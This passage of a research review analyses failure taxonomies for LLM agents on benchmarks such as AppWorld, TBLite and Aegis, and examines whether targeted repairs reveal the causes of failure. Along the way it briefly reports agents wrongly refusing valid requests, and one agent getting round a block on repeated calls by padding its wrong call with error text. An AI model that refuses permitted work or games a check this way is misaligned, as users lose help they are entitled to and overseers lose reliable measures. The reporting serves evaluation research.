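Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, tested such links by supplying the skill in question. They ran Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters in simple games where a program can always compute the best move. In one game, the agent has to remove items from a list by position. Each removal shifts the later items, so the agent must keep track of the current list. The program could show the agent the current list, suggest the next step of an optimal plan, or replace the history with a short statement of the current state.

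Help with planning consistently improved success. The benefit of the other kinds of help depended on the game and the model, and Rakhsha and colleagues report that the effect of these interventions varied with model size. So models of different sizes may need different help even if annotators would label their failed runs the same way.

The models also chose good moves at most steps but completed few of the long tasks. If a task takes 30 correct steps in a row, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 74% of runs, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time succeeds in 40%. Two models could therefore make the same kinds of mistake and have very different success rates.

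### Where mechanical errors grow faster

WorldBench provides the best support for McClendon and colleagues because Ranaldi and colleagues gave small and large models the same office tasks and counted malformed actions in every run, including successful ones.

| Model | Success | Malformed actions per task | Runs that reached the step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.2% | 0.40 | 10% |
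| Qwen3-32B | 48.0% | 0.75 | 19% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.1% | 2.60 | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.5% | 4.50 | 52% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.6% | 4.80 | 55% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 10.8% | 5.10 | 58% |

EuroLLM-9B failed 1.8 times as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro but produced almost 13 times as many malformed actions. Longer runs explain only part of this gap, since EuroLLM-9B took 2.2 times as many steps on the tasks it passed. Malformed actions therefore make up a larger share of small models' failures, although fewer than one in ten failures in the hand-read sample were attributed to them. Factors other than size also matter, since Llama 3.3 70B made more than three times as many malformed actions as Qwen3-32B, a model half its size.

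Suvarna and colleagues' comparison of scaffolds also points to mechanical trouble in small models. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 led Tmax-9B by 18 points with mini-swe-agent, a minimal scaffold. The lead was 37 points with terminus-2, which makes the model write JSON and send keystrokes to a live terminal. GLM-5.2 got its best result with terminus-2 (84.2%), while Tmax-9B got its worst (47.1%). Suvarna and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with the more complicated format.

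The main results come from a different scaffold, vanillux2agent, which was built for small models and tolerates formatting errors. It probably prevented many mechanical failures that GPT-5 would otherwise have labeled. GLM-5.2's success rate with this scaffold is also somewhat uncertain, because it averaged 79.7% over three trials in the scaffold comparison and 72.8% over the 32 attempts.

### How far the two positions conflict

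The two category lists differ too much for a direct comparison. Terminal-Bench's taxonomy has no category for credentials or schema violations, so its results could not show whether small models have more of these failures. GPT-5 might have labelled a lost access token "context loss" and a series of rejected calls "step repetition". McClendon and colleagues' list has no category for weak verification or disobeyed specifications, and GPT-4o may have put such runs under planning or "other".

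The tasks also differ. AppWorld agents have to log in to apps and make unfamiliar API calls, while a terminal agent mostly writes shell commands, which are common in models' training data. The small models aren't equivalent either. Qwen3.5-9B solved 42% of the TBLite tasks in one attempt, and the 4-bit Qwen3-8B solved 3% of the AppWorld tasks.

Both studies could therefore be right about what they measured. McClendon and colleagues' broader contrast goes beyond their data, since Qwen3-8B probably had more planning failures than a strong model has failures in total. Suvarna and colleagues' account also fits the invoice-matching tests, where Qwen2.5 failed far less often at 14 billion parameters than at 3 billion, but both sizes failed mostly in the same category.

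However, smaller or weaker models don't do worse on every kind of failure. Misleading error messages did the most damage to GPT-6 Astra, the largest GPT-6 model tested. GPT-5.2 Pro also seems to leave out required calls slightly more often than the weaker DeepSeek-V3.2, even as a share of all scenarios.

To settle the question, researchers would have to run several sizes of one model family on the same tasks and label every run, including the successful ones, using a list of problems that covers both logins and verification. They should then report how often each problem occurs, both as a share of all runs and as a share of the runs that got far enough for it to occur.

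## Testing a taxonomy by repairing what it names

If a failure label names the cause of a failed run, removing that cause should let the run succeed, but if it names only a symptom, the run will fail again under another label. McClendon and colleagues built repairs for the failures they had found in Qwen3-8B and nearly doubled its success rate on AppWorld, a gain of only five or six tasks. Most of the labels that disappeared were replaced by other labels. Researchers who changed the agent's tools instead of the agent turned many more failures into successes, though mostly with stronger models.

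### What a repair can show

GPT-4o labelled 46 runs as credential failures. If nothing else was wrong in those runs, a repair that always gave Qwen3-8B the right access token would make all 46 succeed and raise the success rate from 3% to 30%. If the agent had lost its tokens because of bad planning, the same repair would hardly change the rate, and GPT-4o would have to label those runs differently.

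Real runs can fall between these extremes because a weak agent has several problems at once. If every task has four obstacles and the agent gets past each with a probability of 0.4, it succeeds in 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, of its runs. Removing one obstacle raises this to 0.4³, or 6.4%. That obstacle did cause failures, but most of the runs it used to stop now fail at another one.

A repair can also fail because the repair itself was bad. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) allow for this when they test explanations of failed multi-agent runs. They edit the plan or instruction at the suspected step and restart the agents from there. A successful rerun supports the explanation, while a failed one counts against it only if the agents carried out the edit. They could confirm or reject between 30% and 60% of their explanations, depending on the tasks.

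A successful repair doesn't prove that a failure had a single cause. Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each rescue the same run. *CausalFlow* (2026) also changes individual steps and reports that many runs can succeed without restarting.

An agent may also succeed on a second try without any help, so Canale and Soulis subtract the success rate of a plain replay from that of each repair. They cite a study of another dataset in which unguided reruns fixed 6.9% of failures, which is more than the whole gain from the repairs to Qwen3-8B.

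### One model in three roles

McClendon and colleagues used the same model, with the same weights, in three roles:

| Role | What it sees | What it does | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | The history, once it passes 24,000 characters or 6,000 tokens | Shortens the middle and copies access tokens and API results exactly | Lost state and credentials |
| Agent | The shortened history and the latest result | Writes the next block of Python | None in particular |
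| Corrector | The agent's code, the documentation for the calls in it, and the last result if that step failed | Diagnoses errors and rewrites the code before AppWorld runs it | Schema violations and loops |

The corrector doesn't see the history, so it can't copy the agent's mistaken reasoning. It is instructed to look up the documentation instead of guessing when it is unsure of a fix.

This scaffold changes several things at once. The corrector lets the model review its code again and supplies documentation that the agent often skipped, and either change could help on its own.

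The summariser may have had less to do than its instructions suggest, because it keeps the first 26 messages and the last six unchanged. A token from the third turn would probably be among the first 26, unless the standing instructions take up most of them. With the 4-bit model, the summariser also shortens histories that would have fitted easily into the 32,768-token window.

### Five or six more tasks

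| Version | Tasks solved, of 168 | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, no scaffold | 9 | 5.4% | 2.8–9.9% |
| 16-bit, full scaffold | 15 | 8.9% | 5.5–14.2% |
| 4-bit, no scaffold | 5 | 3.0% | 1.3–6.8% |
| 4-bit, full scaffold | 10 | 5.9% | 3.3–10.6% |

The intervals are wide and overlap for both versions. The overlap doesn't rule out an improvement, because the agents tried the same tasks with and without the scaffold. A paired test excludes tasks whose outcome stayed the same and checks whether the rest changed mostly in one direction.

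If the 16-bit model gained six tasks and lost none, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If it gained seven and lost one, the figure is 7%. The 4-bit model lost at least one task, its only success at difficulty 3, so it must have gained at least six. A six-to-one split would occur by chance about 13% of the time. The scaffold probably helps a little, but one attempt per task is too few to be confident of that.

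Almost all of the improvement was on the easiest tasks. With the scaffold, the 16-bit model went from 9 to 15 successes at difficulty 1, but it still solved none of the other 111 tasks.

McClendon and colleagues also tested the 4-bit model with the corrector alone, and it solved eight tasks. So the corrector added three tasks, and the summariser added two more, one at difficulty 1 and one at difficulty 2. They describe the gain at difficulty 2 as doubling performance, which means the model solved two tasks instead of one. They did not test the corrector alone on the 16-bit model, where a summariser should be more useful because the window is shorter.

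### How the labels changed

GPT-4o labelled the 4-bit model's failures again after the repairs:

| Primary label | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication or credentials | 46 | 43 | −3 |
| Reasoning or planning | 43 | 54 | +11 |
| Wrong API parameters or schema mismatch | 29 | 15 | −14 |
| Other | 24 | 19 | −5 |
| Missing API call or wrong API name | 13 | 17 | +4 |
| Repetition or loop | 3 | 2 | −1 |
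| Pagination or incomplete iteration | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Formatting or code block | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Context length or token limit | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Tooling runtime error | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| All failures | 163 | 158 | −5 |

The fall in API parameter failures is the clearest change. If the two sets of labels were independent samples, a drop this large would occur by chance about one time in 30. The drop fits the corrector's job of checking argument names against the documentation. But the categories that shrank lost 24 failures between them, while the total number of failures fell by only five.

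The changes in the smallest categories are too small to interpret. McClendon and colleagues say that the fall in loops confirms that hiding the history breaks repetitive cycles, and that the end of context-length failures validates the summariser, but each claim rests on a single run.

The repair also provides a rough test of the proposed cascade, in which skipped documentation leads to rejected calls and then to a lost login. The corrector supplies the documentation before a call runs. If the cascade were common, this should have reduced credential failures along with API parameter failures, but credential failures fell by only three.

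The corrector may have hidden a larger fall by causing new credential failures. On the hardest tasks, it sometimes invented placeholders for tokens it didn't have, so repairing a schema violation could produce a well-formed call with a useless token. This may be why the 4-bit model lost its one success at difficulty 3, both with the corrector alone and with the full scaffold.

The team also built a credential manager but abandoned it because it produced no net improvement. They say that limited computing power kept them from tuning it properly. This left them without a successful repair for the largest category in their taxonomy. One possible explanation is that "credentials" covers several different problems that no single fix can solve. Another is that the manager was poorly implemented, but the paper doesn't describe how it worked.

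### Whether the repairs unmasked planning errors

Planning errors rose from 43 to 54 after the repairs, or from 26.4% to 34.2% of failures. McClendon and colleagues argue that the model plans no worse than before, and that the repairs removed mechanical failures that had hidden its poor planning. The smaller total explains little of the rise in share, since 43 planning errors would be only 27.2% of the new total of 158 failures, so the 11 additional errors need another explanation.

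Unmasking is plausible for an agent with several problems per run. An agent that used to get stuck on a rejected call might now get past it and choose the wrong playlist. But GPT-4o may also have relabelled runs that went no further than before. If an agent had a bad plan all along and also sent malformed calls, GPT-4o might have attributed the failure to the calls while their error messages were visible, and to the plan once the corrector had removed those messages.

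The scaffold could also have created planning errors, because the corrector rewrites code without access to the plan and the summariser may leave out part of the plan. The rise could also be due to chance, since random variation alone would produce a change this large about one time in eight if the two sets of labels were independent samples.

The labels by difficulty don't fit the simplest version of unmasking, in which runs move from API parameters to planning:

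| Difficulty | API parameters, before → after | Planning, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 or 11 → 8 | 11 → 18 |
| 2 and 3 | 18 or 19 → 7 | 32 → 36 |

API parameter failures decreased mostly on the harder tasks, where planning errors rose by only four. Planning errors rose mostly on the easiest tasks, which had few parameter failures to remove, so the new planning labels there must have come largely from other categories, including credentials, which fell from 13 to 8.

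A table of each task's label before and after the repair would show which labels changed and to what. To distinguish unmasking from relabelling, researchers would also have to measure how far each run got. McClendon and colleagues mention that the number of AppWorld's tests a run passes could serve as a finer score, but they report only complete successes. If the repaired runs that still failed passed more of these tests than before, that would support unmasking, whereas if they passed no more, relabelling would be more likely.

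### Removing a symptom

*Feedback That Backfires* gives a clearer example of a repair that removes only a symptom. It tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on 24 tool-use tasks and blocked the model from writing any string that had already failed as a call. Exact repeats fell from 31% to 8% of failed actions, but the success rate stayed at 42%. In one run, the agent kept its wrong call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument.

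By contrast, an instruction not to repeat failed calls raised the success rate to 58%, a gain of four tasks, without clearly reducing repeats. The paper offers no firm explanation. A developer who judged both repairs by how often the agent repeated itself would have chosen the wrong one. Chen, Singh and colleagues found a similar result in CodeGym, where training Qwen3-8B on its own loops removed most of them but barely raised its success rate.

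### Changing the tools instead of the agent

Song, Jayarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, changed the agent's environment but not the agent itself. They collected 142 failed runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 on five kinds of task: airline bookings, retail orders, file systems, customer records and medical records. They divided each task into subtasks and labelled each run by the first subtask that failed, ignoring errors that the agent corrected. This gave six failure modes, and they changed the tools to address five.

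The table shows GPT-4.1's failures on the 150 tasks that they used to design the changes.

| Failure mode | Change to the tools | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent didn't find all the information it needed | Results mention what else is available, such as the total number of records | 13 | 2 |
| It lost track of where it was | Results state the new location after each move | 3 | 1 |
| It misused a tool's output | Results include common sums and sorted lists | 14 | 6 |
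| It broke a rule or wrongly refused a valid request | Tools check the rules and report which actions are allowed | 4 | 4 |
| It didn't follow the user's instructions | None | 7 | 11 |
| It ran out of turns or tokens | Tools also carry out the call that usually comes next | 12 | 8 |
| All failures | | 53 | 32 |

With GPT-4.1, the categories that shrank lost 25 failures, and the total fell by 21. With Qwen3-8B, the categories that shrank lost 24 failures, but the total fell by only five. Song and colleagues' labels therefore look much more like causes of failure, but the models also differ. GPT-4.1 already completed 97 of the 150 tasks, so a run that got past one obstacle had a good chance of finishing.

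Some repairs exposed other problems. On the medical tasks, all ten failures to find information disappeared, but four runs then exceeded the token limit because the agent was collecting more data. On the retail tasks, five runs had run out of turns. The researchers saved turns by making the user profile tool return the user's orders too, and three of the five runs then succeeded. No retail run reached the turn limit any more, so the other two must have failed for another reason.

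Song and colleagues also tested whether the models could process tool outputs. When they gave a model only the information it needed for an operation it had got wrong, such as averaging a list of times, it consistently got the answer right. They conclude that irrelevant text in the context had distracted it. The test is good evidence about the cause because it changes the input but not the operation. The tool changes are harder to interpret, since a tool that returns the average also removes a step the agent had to perform.

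Averaged over the three models, success rates rose by 6.7 to 12.5 percentage points, depending on the kind of task. The average gain was 11.8 points on the tasks used to design the repairs and 7.0 points on 100 tasks held back for testing. The second figure is the better estimate of how well the repairs would work elsewhere. McClendon and colleagues have no clear equivalent to it, because they probably used the same AppWorld tasks for both analysis and testing.

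The changes also helped a small model, xLAM-2 8B, which gained 3.3 points on the first set of tasks and 8.8 on the second. It gained nothing on the file-system tasks, where most of its remaining failures came from not following instructions, the one failure mode without a repair.

### Matching repairs to labels

A repair may help any failing agent a little, whatever went wrong. To test a category, researchers need to know whether its repair helps the runs with that label more than it helps other runs. For a repair *r* and a label *c*, the effect is

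*E*(*r*, *c*) = success rate with *r* − success rate after a plain rerun

with both rates measured on the runs labelled *c*. The label is informative about the repair if *E*(*r*, *c*) is larger than the effect of the same repair on runs with other labels.

Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, come closest to this design. They ran four models on nine benchmarks, changed one part of the system at a time, and repeated every combination three times. They fixed the failure labels before seeing any repair results. The table shows how often each change rescued failed runs by Qwen3.5-9B.

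| Label | Runs | Plain rerun | Written guide | Error feedback | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution, state or answer format | 428 | 4.3% | 18.4% | 33.5% | 48.2% |
| Procedure | 53 | 9.4% | 20.8% | 9.4% | 37.7% |
| Missing knowledge or refusal to answer | 267 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 65.5% |

With error feedback, the scaffold returns error messages and allows up to three retries. Its effect was about 29 points on execution failures and zero on the other two groups, so the execution label predicted where it would help. The guide, a short set of instructions added to the prompt, was meant to fix procedural failures. Its effect was 11 points on those and 14 on execution failures, so the procedural label was no help in deciding when to use it.

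All the procedural failures come from one set of rule-following tasks, and all the knowledge failures come from one factual quiz, so differences between failure types may partly reflect the tasks. Precise labels were also unreliable. When an author checked labels based on logged errors and similar evidence, agreement was low (kappa 0.33). But in 51 of the 63 cases clear enough to judge, the original label and the author's pointed to the same type of repair.

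Jin and colleagues also counted successes that turned into failures. Across seven benchmarks and all four models, 3,886 failed runs succeeded when error feedback was added and 2,340 successful runs failed, some in each group probably by chance. The net gain was 1.8 points. Rerunning only the failures would not have revealed the losses.

### A better test on AppWorld

The same approach could settle what the repairs to Qwen3-8B achieved:

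1. Run the unrepaired agent several times on every task, label the failures, and fix those labels.
2. Test each repair alone on the same tasks, with the same number of attempts. Include a corrector that sees only the code, to separate the effect of a second look from that of the documentation.
3. Remove all signs of the repairs from the records, mix them together, and have people or a judge label the failures without knowing which version produced them.
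4. Report which tasks each repair gained and lost, and how the labels of the remaining failures changed.

The third step matters because McClendon and colleagues' corrector writes its own diagnosis, using a fixed list of errors. If those diagnoses stayed in the records, GPT-4o may have copied them.

Researchers need several attempts per task because the effects are small. Suppose a repair turns failure into success in 5% of paired attempts and success into failure in 2%, a net gain of three percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gain at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 580 pairs of attempts, or three to four pairs for each of the 168 tasks. In practice they would need more, because attempts at the same task tend to end the same way.
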